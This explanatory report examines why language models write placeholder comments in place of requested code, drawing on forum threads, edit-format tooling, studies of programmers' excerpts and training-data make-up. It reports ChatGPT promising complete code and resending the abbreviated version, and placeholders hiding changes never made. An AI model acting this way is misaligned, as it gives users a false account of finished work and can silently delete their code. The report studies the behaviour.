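# Do language models leave out code because programmers do? Placeholder comments, training data and diff formats

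## What is placeholder elision, and what does the training-data explanation claim?

Placeholder elision means writing a comment or a row of dots in place of code that somebody asked for in full. Large language models, the text-predicting programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, do this when they write or rewrite source files. A comment used this way is called an elision comment. Common wordings are "... existing code ...", "# Rest of the code" and "add logic here".

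The behaviour became notorious in 2023. In *Prompts to stop abbreviations in code?*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one ChatGPT user describes pasting in scripts of 100 to 200 lines, asking for the modified script with nothing left out, and getting back less than half of it, with comments such as "Omitted for brevity" in place of the missing code. When the user complained, ChatGPT apologised, promised the complete code, and sent the same abbreviated code again. By the end of that November, people were commonly calling the behaviour laziness, and Digital Trends covered it as news in *Here’s why people are saying GPT-4 is getting ‘lazy’*.

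Later models also omit code. In *Leveraging Design-Aware Context in Large Language Models for Code Comment Generation*, Mitra, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) asked five models from 2024 and 2025 to add comments to whole C and C++ files. The models returned a smaller share of the code as files got larger. DeepSeek-R1 replaced function bodies with dots in braces, which is placeholder elision. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini kept the core code but dropped macros, and Codestral 25.01 left out whole functions. Dropping code without a marker is a different fault, and a theory about abbreviation does not obviously explain it.

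Programmers who answer a question on a forum or review a colleague's code often show the few lines that matter and mark the rest with dots. Language models learn from vast quantities of such writing. According to the convention account, models leave out code because they learned this habit and apply it where it does not fit.

### One edit, four replies

Suppose a web shop keeps its order handling in `orders.py`, a Python file of 200 lines. Ten of them work out the postage:

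```python
def shipping_cost(order):
    """Return the postage for an order, in euros."""
    weight = sum(item.weight for item in order.items)
    if weight <= 1:
        cost = 4
    elif weight <= 5:
        cost = 7
    else:
        cost = 12
    return cost
```

Orders above 100 euros should now ship free, so the last line of the function has to change. The shop's programmer gives a model the file and the request, and a program saves whatever the model returns. The model and the program must share an edit format, which is the layout the model uses to return a change so that the program can apply it. Aider is an open-source command-line tool for editing code with language models, and its manual page *Edit formats* describes the usual formats.

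The whole-file format is the simplest. The model returns all 200 lines with one changed, and the program overwrites the old file. The result is right if the model copies the other 199 lines correctly, but this is slow and costly for a one-line change.

Now suppose the model, still under the whole-file format, returns this:

```python
# ... existing code ...

def shipping_cost(order):
    """Return the postage for an order, in euros."""
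    weight = sum(item.weight for item in order.items)
    if weight <= 1:
        cost = 4
    elif weight <= 5:
        cost = 7
    else:
        cost = 12
    return 0 if order.total > 100 else cost

# ... existing code ...
```

As before, the program overwrites `orders.py`. The file now contains only the postage function and two comments, and about 190 lines are gone. Python ignores comments, so the file loads without an error. The error comes later, when another part of the shop's code calls one of the deleted functions. A person who got the same reply in a chat window would have pasted the new function over the old one and lost nothing.

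The makers of Sweep, a coding assistant that applied GPT-4's edits to a project automatically, tried to have the program restore the omitted lines. Lu (2023), in *Why getting GPT-4 to modify files is hard*, describes a filter that compared the old file with the new one, looked for comments containing "rest" or "remaining", and restored the lines each comment had replaced. This worked when the comments were inside functions. It failed when GPT-4 was asked to add a function and returned the top of the file, a single "# Rest of code..." comment and the new function. The comparison program matched parts of the new function to a similar old one, and the filter produced a file with none of the four old functions. Lu argues that no algorithm could have solved this, because the comment is ambiguous. It might stand for all the old functions, or for all but the last, with the new function replacing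 that one. In its first weeks, Sweep deleted large stretches of its users' code this way.

The third reply is a SEARCH/REPLACE block, which pairs a passage to find in the file with the text to put in its place:

```
orders.py
<<<<<<< SEARCH
        cost = 12
    return cost
=======
        cost = 12
    return 0 if order.total > 100 else cost
>>>>>>> REPLACE
```

The program finds the upper passage and replaces it with the lower one. The model never outputs the other 198 lines. If the upper passage matches nothing in the file, the program can reject the edit.

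The fourth is a unified diff, the standard patch format and the default output of `git diff`, the command with which most developers inspect their changes:

```
--- orders.py
+++ orders.py
@@ ... @@
     else:
         cost = 12
-    return cost
+    return 0 if order.total > 100 else cost
```

A minus sign marks a line to remove, a plus sign a line to add, and a leading space a line to keep. A hunk is one continuous changed passage plus the few unchanged lines around it. Ordinary diffs have line numbers between the @ signs, but the patch program can often find the right place from the unchanged lines alone, according to a contributor to *How to generate automatically applicable file diffs with ChatGPT?*. Aider leaves the numbers out because GPT models handle them badly, according to its *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy*. It treats each hunk as a search and replacement, finding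 the lines marked with a space or minus and replacing them with the lines marked with a space or plus. The saved file is the same as after the third reply, with one line changed and 199 intact.

Both formats allow a model to leave out unchanged code but don't force it to. Aider's *GPT code editing benchmarks* reports that GPT-3.5 often put the entire old file in the upper half of such a block and the entire new file in the lower half, which is worse than sending the whole file once. The formats also don't prevent an elision comment among the new lines from ending up in the file. If the upper half of a block holds all ten lines of `shipping_cost` and the lower half holds its first line and "# ... existing code ...", the program will replace the function's body with the comment. After Sweep switched to search-and-replace pairs, Lu still saw an occasional "# Rest of code" when GPT-4 rewrote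 long passages.

Some newer tools no longer extract edits from a model's prose. *editblock* (2026), a small package for applying edits, has dropped both SEARCH/REPLACE blocks and whole-file listings, according to its documentation. The model now sends each edit as a tool call, a structured message with the file's path in its own field. The package still has to match the model's text against the file.

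### Unchanged, moved and new code

The comments in the elided reply above stand for existing code that should stay as it is. Elision comments also appear in two other situations, where the omission is harder to excuse.

When code is moved, the model has to write it again in the new place, even though it already exists. If the shop's programmer wants `shipping_cost` in a separate file, `postage.py`, a model may write the function's first line there and follow it with "include original method body". Aider built a benchmark from 89 requests roughly like this one, each to move a method out of its class. It chose them because they tended to make GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's model of late 2023, elide code. A diff has no shorthand for moved code, so all ten lines have to appear again, each with a plus sign.

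When a programmer asks for new code, a placeholder stands in for code that does not exist yet. For example, the programmer asks for a function that handles refunds, and the model supplies a name, a list of arguments and the comment "add refund logic here". The user who started the forum thread also requested scripts from scratch and got back comments of the form "logic for" some part of the program "here".

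The human habit of leaving out code makes the most sense when the code is unchanged. The person who asked already has the missing lines in an open file, and repeating them would make the answer harder to find. With moved code, the reader still has the lines, but copying them across was most of the job. With new code, nobody has the lines, and the comment just restates the request. Programmers do leave gaps for new code deliberately, especially in teaching. The Exercism exercises that Aider used as an earlier benchmark consist of instructions and a stub, a skeleton of named functions for the learner to fill in. But that is a separate convention, in which the code is left out so that the learner can write it. Anyone who traces "add logic here" to human text therefore has to point to stubs and templates, not to forum answers that show only what changed.

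A placeholder comment can also look like harmless abbreviation while hiding work that the model has not done. The same forum user reports that the parts ChatGPT marked as unchanged often did need changes, for instance when a script had to move from one interface library to another. Later replies then referred to code in the gaps that had never existed.

### The account as three claims

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing, including web pages, forums, documentation and code. In post-training, they turn this text predictor into an assistant by training it further on sample answers, people's ratings of answers, and tasks they can score. A habit of eliding code could start in either stage, and post-training could strengthen or weaken one that started in pretraining.

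The convention account makes three claims.

1. The habit comes from human text. Models write elision comments because programmers write them.
2. The model applies the habit where the reader cannot fill the gap, typically because a program saves the reply as it stands.
3. Diffs reduce elision because they make the omission correct. A model that is going to leave out unchanged code anyway can do so in a diff without harm.

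These claims could be true or false independently of one another. Models might learn the wording of elision comments from human text but learn to use them from post-training that favoured short answers, in which case the first claim would be true only of the wording. A model might also elide code just as often for a human reader as for a program, but do more damage in one case than in the other. Then there would be no misjudgement of the reader to explain. The third claim could hold even if the first is wrong, because a format that doesn't require a model to retype 190 lines gives it no reason to leave them out, whatever made it reluctant to retype them. Success with diffs is therefore weak evidence about where the habit came from.

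### Who has put it forward

No paper appears to set out the three claims together or test them as a set. They are spread across developers' posts, tool documentation and forum threads. Most of these sources date from 2023, and nearly all are informal.

The first claim has the least published support. In *Prompts to stop abbreviations in code?* one participant calls the omission of earlier code "a trained behavior" and cites a 150-line function that the model will not write out a second time, but does not connect the training with anything programmers wrote. Bloggers complain more generally that models imitate tutorials that skip error handling and validation for brevity. That is a similar argument about a different omission, since a tutorial without error handling need not contain any elision comment. Forum users favour a rival explanation, cost. The first poster in *Prompts to stop abbreviations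 in code?* was sure that OpenAI had changed ChatGPT to save tokens, the word fragments in which providers measure text, and said the trouble began only after an update. A participant in *Why does Chatgpt not understand "send no placeholder" when coding?* suspected fine-tuning, a form of post-training, towards the shortest answer that still counts as complete. None of these posters could see how OpenAI trained its models, so although their posts are decent evidence of what users received, they are poor evidence of the cause.

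Lu clearly states at least half of the second claim. A person using ChatGPT can easily resolve "# Rest of the code", Lu observes, but an algorithm cannot, which is why customers found that ChatGPT could do tasks at which Sweep failed. This explains why elision causes problems when a program reads the code, but leaves open whether GPT-4 elided because it was writing as if for a person. Aider comes close to that claim in remarking that the whole-file format closely resembles the way ChatGPT returns snippets in ordinary chats, though the remark was about ease of formatting, not elision. OpenAI knew of the general difficulty. Its *Model Spec* (2024), which describes how its models should behave, gives the example of a request for code with no information about the setting, and considers whether the assistant should reply with a chatty explanation or just runnable code.

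The forum users also disagreed on a point that bears on the second claim. One had never seen ChatGPT omit code that it had not already typed out. The first poster objected that the omissions came in the first reply of a new conversation, but that poster had just pasted the script in. By the human convention, both people can see code that either has supplied, so the two reports conflict less than they seemed to.

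The third claim, which this report calls the channel explanation, is that diffs help by giving the model a correct way to leave code out. Of the claims, this is the one readers are most likely to attribute to aider, because switching to unified diffs cut GPT-4 Turbo's elision to a third of its previous level on aider's own benchmark. Aider's manual page gives a different explanation, called the addressee explanation here, which is that with diffs GPT writes as if for a program rather than a person, and the patch program's rigid input format encourages rigour. The page also says that a unified diff needs only the changed parts of a file, but it treats this as a gain in efficiency and doesn't connect it to the reduction in lazy coding. Connecting the two is a natural inference, but it has a problem, because the SEARCH/REPLACE blocks that aider was replacing also let a model leave out unchanged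 code.

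## How do programmers mark omitted code, and when is the omission correct?

Programmers left code out of what they showed one another long before language models existed. The most detailed study of how they do it is Ying and Robillard's *Selection and Presentation Practices for Code Example Summarization* (2014). They hoped to build a tool that shortens code examples automatically, and began by watching people do it by hand.

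### Sixteen programmers and a three-line limit

Ying and Robillard took 52 code fragments, each at least ten lines long, from the official Android programming guides. They recruited 16 people with at least a year of Java experience, seven of whom had developed software professionally. Three participants shortened each fragment, producing 156 summaries. The participants thought aloud as they worked, so the researchers also have the participants' reasons for their choices.

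Participants could use at most three lines for a summary and were asked to imagine it on a search engine's results page. None of them wrote their summaries only by copying lines. Twelve of the 16 replaced blocks of code with dots or a comment. Four of these used only dots, four only comments, and four both. Participants used dots and comments about equally often to replace a run of several statements (29 and 22 times). Of the seven people who left out whole methods (functions that belong to a class), six used comments.

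One fragment showed how to handle the two buttons of a dialog box. A participant kept the method for the "yes" button and let a comment stand for its twin:

```java
void onDialogPositiveClick(DialogFragment dialog) {//same for negative click }
```

This resembles "rest of the code remains the same" but gives the reader more information. Of the ten comments that replaced whole methods, eight listed the methods by name. Such a list would have resolved the ambiguity of the "# Rest of code..." comment that Sweep's filter could not handle.

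The participants marked gaps so that readers would know about them. One put dots wherever lines were missing because otherwise "it's less clear there's other stuff in there". Comments carry more information than dots but take up more room, which mattered because the participants had only three lines to fill.

Participants decided what to cut based on who they imagined would read the code. Seven cut code because the reader would find it obvious. Nobody kept the error-handling blocks. One participant reasoned that anyone who works with network connections knows they can fail, and another that the reader's editor would complain about the missing block anyway. When a fragment treated several cases alike, participants often kept one and trusted the reader to infer the others. They also kept some code for the reader's sake. Four mentioned keeping lines that are easy to forget, and one was unhappy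 about cutting a call to the parent class because someone might copy the short version and miss the call.

The participants disagreed about whether a summary should still compile. Four thought this was important, most often because they wanted to copy and paste the result. One of them would accept code that did not compile if the reader could immediately see what needed fixing. Another participant did not mind if it failed to compile, because the code editor would suggest fixes.

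The three-line limit restricts what these counts can show. Someone who has to fit ten or more lines into three will leave something out, whatever their habits. Ying and Robillard acknowledge that the limit forced choices people might not otherwise have made, and they make no claim about how often programmers use these practices in general. The counts of 29 and 22 describe how people mark a gap once they need one. The study also fits the cost explanation that forum users favour about as well as it fits the convention account, because these people left out code when they were short of space.

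Omissions are better evidence of a habit when no length limit forces them. *What Makes a Good Code Example?* (Nasehi, Sillito, Maurer and Burns, 2012) examines highly rated answers on Stack Overflow, the question-and-answer site for programmers. Ying and Robillard report its findings that the code in these answers is typically under four lines and shorter than similar code in other answers to the same question, and that concise examples contain "place-holders, such as comments or ellipses", which reduce the code to a skeleton of a solution.

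A skeleton differs slightly from an abbreviated file because its gaps may be where the reader's own code should go, which makes it closer to the stubs that teachers write. Buse and Weimer found another use in the official Java documentation, where dots stood for a value that depends on the context. So three dots in human-written code may mean lines the reader already has, lines the reader must write, or a value to fill in, and the reader works out which from the surroundings.

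### How much Stack Overflow code is incomplete?

Two studies give figures for incompleteness, and it is tempting to read them as figures for elision. They measure something else.

*Understanding Stack Overflow Code Fragments* (Treude and Robillard, 2017) compares 120 Java fragments from accepted Stack Overflow answers to "how to" questions, ten for each of twelve topics, with 40 from Kode Java, a curated tutorial site. Two annotators checked every fragment for seven faults, including incompleteness. A fragment was incomplete if it clearly lacked other code that a reader needs to understand it, such as the code that calls it, or if it used an undefined variable. After Treude settled the annotators' disagreements, 57 of the 120 Stack Overflow fragments and none of the 40 from Kode Java counted as incomplete.

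The researchers had stripped all comments from the fragments beforehand, including any that marked omitted code, so the figure of 57 doesn't measure how often people write "rest of your code here". It may well understate how often they leave code out, because the researchers also excluded answers that referred explicitly to code in the question, where one would most expect a programmer to show only the changed lines. The annotators also often disagreed. Across all seven faults, both saw a fault in 68 cases and only one did in 218.

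Even so, 57 against none is a big difference, and it suggests that whether people leave code out depends more on where they are writing than on their being programmers. A tutorial can include the whole program, while people answering a question usually give only part of one.

In *From Query to Usable Code*, Yang, Hussain and Lopes (2016) used software instead of annotators to test about three million snippets from accepted answers in an April 2014 copy of Stack Overflow. They used the standard tools for each language to check whether each snippet parsed, meaning that its grammar was valid. Of the snippets that parsed, they then tried to compile those in Java and C# and run those in Python and JavaScript.

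| Language | Parses | Compiles or runs |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 76% | 26% (runs) |
| JavaScript | 66% | 20% (runs) |
| C# | 16% | 0.1% (compiles) |
| Java | 4% | 1% (compiles) |

Much of the gap in parse rates between Java and Python snippets comes from the languages' syntax rules, so it doesn't show that Java programmers omit far more code. Java requires every statement to sit inside a class, so a valid line fails to parse on its own, while the same line in Python passes. After Yang and colleagues excluded single-word snippets, 6% of the Java snippets parsed. When they used a script to add missing class wrappers and semicolons, the share rose to 19%.

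Elision comments barely affect these rates, because all four languages allow comments and a snippet with "rest of the code" in a comment can parse as well as a complete one. In Python 3, a function whose body is just three dots, with no comment marker, will even run. The Python figures also include many trivial snippets, because the researchers counted anything formatted as code, even a single word in the middle of a sentence. In a sample of 50 Python snippets that ran, 64% were single words.

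In a smaller check in the same study, Yang and colleagues read 50 multi-line Python snippets that ran without error. Of these, 33 answered the question in full, and 12 were correct but incomplete, so the reader had to combine them with other code.

Their example of a correct but incomplete answer concerns a program for staging fights between teams. The person asking has a class with several methods and wants to know why new participants end up in both teams at once. The accepted answer explains that the objects are sharing their lists, and gives this:

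```python
def __init__(self):
    self.participants = []
    self.teams = []
    self.attacked = []
    self.fighting = 0
```

The answer adds that all the other classes need the same change. It omits the asker's other methods without a comment to mark where they would be. The asker has to put the new method in the right class and write the equivalent for the other classes. It is an excellent answer for that person, but replacing the file with it would delete their other methods.

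The answer also contains no elision comment, which is a problem for the convention account. That account assumes that models learn two habits from human text, showing only the relevant lines and writing a comment where the others were. An answer like this one has only the first, so a model that had learned from nothing else would return five lines without a comment marking the omission.

There seems to be no published count of how often people write the comment as well. The closest source is a 2022 thesis by Weeraddana, *A Qualitative Study*, which categorizes 598 highly rated answers to 300 "how to" questions about JavaScript, Java and Python. One category is snippets with placeholders, defined as parts that the reader has to remove or replace. Weeraddana found that answerers write these inconsistently, with some using a comment, some using dots, and some using a statement that prints a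 message. But most placeholders under that definition are slots for the reader's own code, so even an exact count of the category would mix skeletons with abbreviated files.

Weeraddana also found that 189 of the 598 answers, roughly a third, reused code or data from the question. The people answering were writing for someone who already had part of the program.

### The written rules and when they appeared

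Organisations that publish documentation have turned the habit of marking omitted code into rules. The dates matter because a rule published after a model's training data was collected cannot have influenced the model, and is evidence only that the habit existed.

Google's style guide for developer documentation tells writers to mark omitted code with a comment in the sample's language rather than with dots. Its example is a configuration file with the comment "Several lines of code are omitted here". The guide also tells writers not to put a click-to-copy button on a block with omitted code, presumably because people who use the button tend to paste without reading.

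According to the guide's list of changes, Google told its writers on April 11, 2022 to mark omitted code with three dots, and switched to an explanatory comment on January 22, 2024. By then ChatGPT users had been complaining for months about replies full of "Omitted for brevity", so Google's current rule cannot explain those replies. The earlier rule would have encouraged dots instead.

MDN Web Docs is a reference site for web developers. Its undated *Guidelines for writing code examples* begins by warning contributors that readers will copy the examples and may use them in live products. It recommends keeping a block to about 15 to 25 lines if possible. If the code is much longer, contributors should show the most useful part and link to the complete example, and they should say when a snippet is incomplete. In July 2022, MDN's contributors appear to have turned bare dots in the site's examples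 into comments so that Prettier, the program that formats MDN's code, could parse the examples.

MongoDB's *Code Examples*, part of the company's style guide, still prescribed dots for omitted code as of December 2025. Its sample is JSON-style data, and JSON does not allow comments, so Google's rule could not apply there. MongoDB's code blocks have a copy button by default. Writers can turn it off for code that readers are not meant to copy, but the company does not link this option to omitted code.

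The choice between dots and comments affects what happens when somebody pastes abridged code into a file. In Java or JavaScript, bare dots in place of a block are an error, so the programmer finds out immediately. A comment is valid in any language that has comments, so the damaged file may load and fail later, as `orders.py` did after the elided reply in the shop example. Comments make an example clearer to people and easier for formatters to handle, but they also make a careless paste harder to notice. For that reason, Google's ban on copy buttons makes good sense alongside its comment rule.

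This is weak evidence about why models leave out code. The rules come from a few organisations and cover a small part of the code that people publish, and two of the three guides don't give a date for their rules. The guides do show that experienced technical writers consider leaving code out normal and expect someone to read the mark left in its place.

### What reviewers leave out

In code review, a colleague reads a change before it goes into the project. The reviewer usually sees a diff, in which Git by default shows three unchanged lines on each side of a change. On GitHub, which hosts the code of many projects, the reviewer can click to show the rest.

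Diff software leaves out code according to a fixed rule. The line numbers between the @ signs already show where there is a gap, so nobody writes "existing code" between two hunks, even when the diff omits thousands of lines.

Reviewers also write remarks, which they attach to particular lines. Suppose the shop's programmer had changed `shipping_cost` but got the condition wrong. A reviewer might select the function and write this underneath:

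```python
def shipping_cost(order):
    ...
    return 0 if order.total > 100 else cost
```

Nobody would misunderstand the remark, because the programmer has the file open, can see which function it belongs to, and will type in the new last line.

GitHub also lets a reviewer put replacement text in a block called a suggested change. When the programmer clicks to accept it, GitHub replaces the lines the reviewer selected with that text. If the reviewer had selected the whole function and written the same three lines as a suggested change, the click would delete the code that calculates the postage. The file would still load, because Python accepts the dots, but it would fail at the first order of 100 euros or less, because the function would reach its return statement without having calculated the cost.

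A reviewer writing to the same colleague about the same function has to follow opposite conventions in the two cases, although the only visible difference is the label at the top of the block. People can do this because they know what will happen to the text after they send it.

### Three conditions for leaving code out

The cases so far suggest when it is correct to show only part of a piece of code:

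1. The reader has the original, or can easily get it.
2. The reader can tell where the new piece goes and what it replaces.
3. The reader will do the merging.

| Situation | Has the original? | Knows where it goes? | Will merge it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum answer about the asker's own code | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Excerpt in documentation | If there is a link to it | If the text explains it | Yes, if they want to use it |
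| Snippet in a review comment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Suggested change accepted with a click | Yes | Yes | No, GitHub pastes it as it stands |
| Whole-file reply that a program saves | Yes, until it overwrites the file | Not from a vague comment | No |

The first condition is looser in practice than it sounds. The reader only needs to be able to supply the missing code without much trouble, and having the original is the surest way to do that. The participants who cut error handling from their summaries assumed that the reader could write those lines or that an editor would ask for them, not that the reader already had them. A comment such as "add refund logic here" does not meet even this looser condition.

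The third condition requires the reader to be willing to merge the code, as well as able to. Programmers don't always think merging is worth the work. *How Do Developers Utilize Source Code From Stack Overflow* (2018) includes a survey of 453 open-source developers, slightly more of whom preferred rewriting code from question-and-answer sites to reusing it. One reason they gave was the difficulty of fitting it into their own projects. Someone who answers a forum question can reasonably leave that work to the asker, since the answer is a favour and the asker knows the project better, but a paid assistant whose task is to edit the file should do the merging itself.

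The last row of the table separates the problem of lacking the original file from that of lacking a way to merge the reply into it. A program that saves a whole-file reply has the original, because it is about to overwrite it, but has no step to merge the two versions. Sweep's developers added such a step and then had trouble meeting the second condition.

By these conditions, a model can also be wrong to leave out code when a person will read the reply. The ChatGPT user who pasted in a script and asked for all of it back had the original and could probably have found where each piece belonged, but had declined to do the merging by asking for the complete script. A colleague given the same request would know not to use the usual shorthand, even though the reader and the code had not changed.

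## How could a model learn the convention and use it in the wrong place?

A programmer who sends half a file to someone who needed all of it will soon get a complaint, but a language model in pretraining gets none, because it is trained only on text. The convention account traces the habit of leaving out code to excerpts, but most published code is in complete files, where nobody has a reason to write "rest of the code remains the same". So the account has to explain why the habit turns up when somebody asks an assistant for a complete file.

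### Files and excerpts in the training data

OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's training data, so nobody outside the company can count the excerpts in it. Three open projects have published the make-up of their data. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the data for StarCoder2, a family of models that specialise in code. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes of openly licensed text for *The Common Pile v0.1* and trained two general models, called Comma, on a filtered version. *Olmo 3* (2025) covers a general-purpose family of models from the Allen Institute for AI.

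The table gives the amounts in tokens. An issue is a bug report or request on GitHub with the discussion under it, and a pull request is a proposed change with its reviews.

| Kind of text | StarCoder2 (largest model) | Comma | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source files | 775 billion (85%) | 130 billion (13%) | 409 billion (7%) |
| Question-and-answer forums | 10 billion (1%) | 135 billion (13%) | not listed separately |
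| Issues and pull requests | 31 billion (3%) | 61 billion (6%) | not listed separately |
| Documentation | 1.6 billion (0.2%) | not listed separately | not listed separately |
| Web pages | 14 billion (2%), on mathematics | 87 billion (9%) | 4,510 billion (76%) |
| All text | 913 billion | 999 billion | 5,930 billion |

The StarCoder2 figures count each text once, and the other two columns include repeats.

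StarCoder2's data has 76 tokens of source files for every token from Stack Overflow, but some of those files are largely prose and excerpts. Markdown, the simple markup GitHub projects use for instructions and manuals, takes up 244 of the 1,923 gigabytes, more than any programming language. Lozhkov and colleagues kept that much because they expected it to contain documentation. Their separate documentation collection is far smaller, but it includes MDN Web Docs, so StarCoder2 may have trained on pages that follow MDN's practice for marking omitted code.

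The raw Common Pile has a similar imbalance, with 4,775 gigabytes of source code and 104 gigabytes from Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow. Kandpal and colleagues kept only well-documented, educational code, which left 260 gigabytes, compared with 90 from Stack Exchange. They then repeated the code twice and the forum text six times, because they had trained small models on one source at a time and found that the largest sources were not the best. As a result, the Comma models were trained on slightly more Stack Exchange text than source code. The Stack Exchange figure includes sites on subjects like cooking, so the programming share is smaller.

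The balance between source code and programming help is harder to judge for Olmo 3, because forum posts, blogs and tutorials are mixed in with its other web pages. If about 9% of the web text were programming help, it would equal the source code in volume. The developers gave extra weight to pages on software development. They also scored web pages with a classifier and repeated the best-scoring pages up to seven times. The classifier's examples of good text came from question-and-answer and chat collections, including logs of people's conversations with ChatGPT, so a page that read like a helpful answer had a better chance of being included.

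Complete files clearly dominate the training data of a specialist code model. They may dominate much less in the data of general models, which are closer to the assistants people complained about.

### Why a majority of complete files doesn't settle the matter

The convention account could be true even if a large majority of the files in the training data were complete, because the best prediction of the next token depends on the kind of document. After the last line of `shipping_cost` in `orders.py`, the next thing is probably another function, but after the same line in a forum answer, it may well be the end of the snippet, a sentence of explanation or a comment that stands for the rest of the file. A model that made the same prediction in both places would do badly in both, so training pushes it to tell them apart. Another million source files would improve its predictions in source files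 but hardly affect those in forum answers.

Xie and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, gave this idea a mathematical form. They assumed that each training document has a hidden property, called a concept, that shapes all of its text. To predict well, a model has to infer the concept from the text so far. They proved that in an idealised setting this inference is enough to explain how a model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, and they reproduced the effect with small models on artificial data. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argued that models also infer things about the likely writer of a text, such as the writer's beliefs and goals. In a forum answer, the writer believes that the asker already has the file, and the writer's goal is to show what to change.

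Neither work deals with omitted code, so applying them to it is an extrapolation, but a natural one because a chat request looks a lot like a forum question. According to *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025), the format of Stack Exchange "dovetails nicely with common use-cases of LLMs". Kandpal and colleagues likewise describe forum discussions as useful for teaching models to answer questions and hold conversations. So developers include this text partly because they want assistants to respond as people on forums do. According to the convention account, models learned to omit code from this text as well as to be helpful.

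The layout of a chat reply also suggests that the code is an excerpt. Assistants usually put code in a Markdown fenced block, with a line of three backticks above the code and another below. Source files don't have fences around their contents, but writers use them to quote code inside other text, such as project instructions, issues and review comments, and quoted code is usually an excerpt. This cue must be weaker in some corpora. Kandpal and colleagues, for example, converted their forum posts to plain text, which probably removed the fences.

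### An example with invented numbers

Suppose there are only two kinds of document, forum answers and source files. Suppose also that a model's continuation contains an elision comment 30% of the time if the document is a forum answer and 1% of the time if it is a source file. Somebody pastes in `orders.py` and asks for free shipping above 100 euros, and the wording of the request makes the model treat the exchange as a forum answer with probability 0.7 and as a source file with probability 0.3. All these numbers are invented. The overall rate of elision is then

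0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.213

or 21.3% of replies. Nearly all of it comes from the first term. Now suppose the prompt looks much more like the inside of a code project, so that the probability of a forum answer falls to 0.1:

0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.039

The rate drops to 3.9%, less than a fifth of what it was, although the model has learned nothing new about forums or files. If the convention explanation is right, how often a model leaves out code should depend this strongly on what the request looks like.

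A majority of complete files in the training data gives little protection, because the wording of a request can still make a forum answer the more likely continuation. In StarCoder2's data, source files outweigh Stack Overflow by 76 to one in tokens, a rough measure of how common each kind of document is. For a forum answer to have a probability of 0.7, the request would have to be about 176 times as likely to occur in a forum post as in a source file. That factor is easy to believe, because a source file would very rarely begin with a paragraph of English asking someone to change the postage rules. In Comma's data, where the two amounts are nearly equal, a factor of a little over two would be enough.

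Real cases involve more than two kinds of document. The sum would need a third kind, the exercise or template, to account for a placeholder such as "add refund logic here". The probabilities also shift during a reply, because everything the model writes becomes part of the text it continues. A friendly opening sentence followed by a code fence makes a forum answer more likely, and so does an elision comment earlier in the conversation. The ChatGPT user who complained about an abbreviated script might have got an apology and then the same abbreviated script because the faulty reply was still in the conversation as an example to follow.

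### Can a document's source steer a model?

The example assumes that a model behaves differently depending on the kind of document it appears to be continuing. Experiments that label the sources of training documents support this in a general way. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), researchers put each document's web address before its text during pretraining, then dropped the addresses towards the end so that the model would also work without them. This made pretraining up to 33% faster. Afterwards, including a suitable address in the prompt could improve the model's results on various tasks and reduce harmful output. The researchers say they don't understand the mechanism by which the labels help, and they did not study how post-training, which every assistant goes through, affects this.

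Labels may have a drawback. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) compares models trained with and without labels on artificial languages, where the researchers know the hidden properties of every text. The models trained with labels were worse at inferring those properties from a short prompt, but did about as well as the others with a longer one.

StarCoder2's training data had similar labels. Lozhkov and colleagues started source files, notebooks and pull requests with different markers, but used the same marker for Stack Overflow posts and GitHub issues. They also added the project's name and file paths to source files half of the time, so that the model could work without them too. In principle, a user of such a model can ask for a source file by starting the prompt the way source files start in the training data. A chat user who types a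 one-line request gives no such signal, and the experiment with artificial languages suggests that a model trained with labels would guess wrong most often when the prompt is short.

None of these researchers measured how often models leave out code. Their results make it plausible that the apparent source of a text can change that rate, but the numbers in the example could be wrong by any amount.

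### The form without its conditions

A model could learn to write elision comments but learn the wrong conditions for using them. People leave code out when the reader has the original, can tell where the new code goes and will merge it. These conditions are about the reader, so a model can learn them only to the extent that the text reflects them.

Lozhkov et al. and Kandpal et al. keep each forum question together with its answers, so any code the asker posted comes before the answer in the training text. A model could learn from this that writers tend to leave out code that is already on the page. That would be accurate for forums but wrong for file editing, where the user pastes in the whole file to get the whole file back. The model would have a stronger cue to omit code when the user had supplied more of it.

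Merging leaves almost no trace in the training data, even when the asker pastes badly and loses half a program, because it happens in the asker's editor after the answer is finished. The training objective can't make up for this, because it only measures how well the model predicts the next token. If the person who answered wrote "rest of your code here", then predicting those words is correct, even if the asker's file was ruined. The wording is easy to learn because it has a few common variants, fits on a line and appears in a predictable place, just before or after the changed code.

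Pull requests are a partial exception. In StarCoder2's data, each one starts with the original code and follows the reviewers' comments and the resulting changes through each round. The data can therefore show both the fragment a reviewer suggested and what the programmer did with it. It includes nearly twice as much pull request text as Stack Overflow text. But Lozhkov and colleagues cut much of the original code to fit long pull requests into a short training window. They included a changed file in full only 20% of the time and otherwise showed the changed parts with up to 32 lines on either side. When the diff attached to a review comment was longer than 10,000 characters, they removed the diff and kept the comment, so the model is trained on the comment without the code that the programmer could see.

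Preparing data creates other gaps that no human author chose. For instance, Lozhkov and colleagues cut the middle out of GitHub issue comments longer than 100 lines.

Training can also teach a model to fill gaps. In fill-in-the-middle training, developers cut a file into a beginning, a middle and an end, and move the middle to the last position. The model then learns to write the missing code in full, using the text on both sides of the gap. The StarCoder2 developers selected half of the code projects for this and rearranged about half of the pieces in them. Olmo 3's developers did it to half of the code documents in one of their later datasets. The method works because the missing code appears at the end of the training example, whereas a forum answer that leaves out code doesn't supply it afterward. It is unclear whether the skill carries over from specially marked gaps to ordinary chat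 replies. The complaints from 2023 suggest that it did not carry over reliably, if the models concerned had this training at all.

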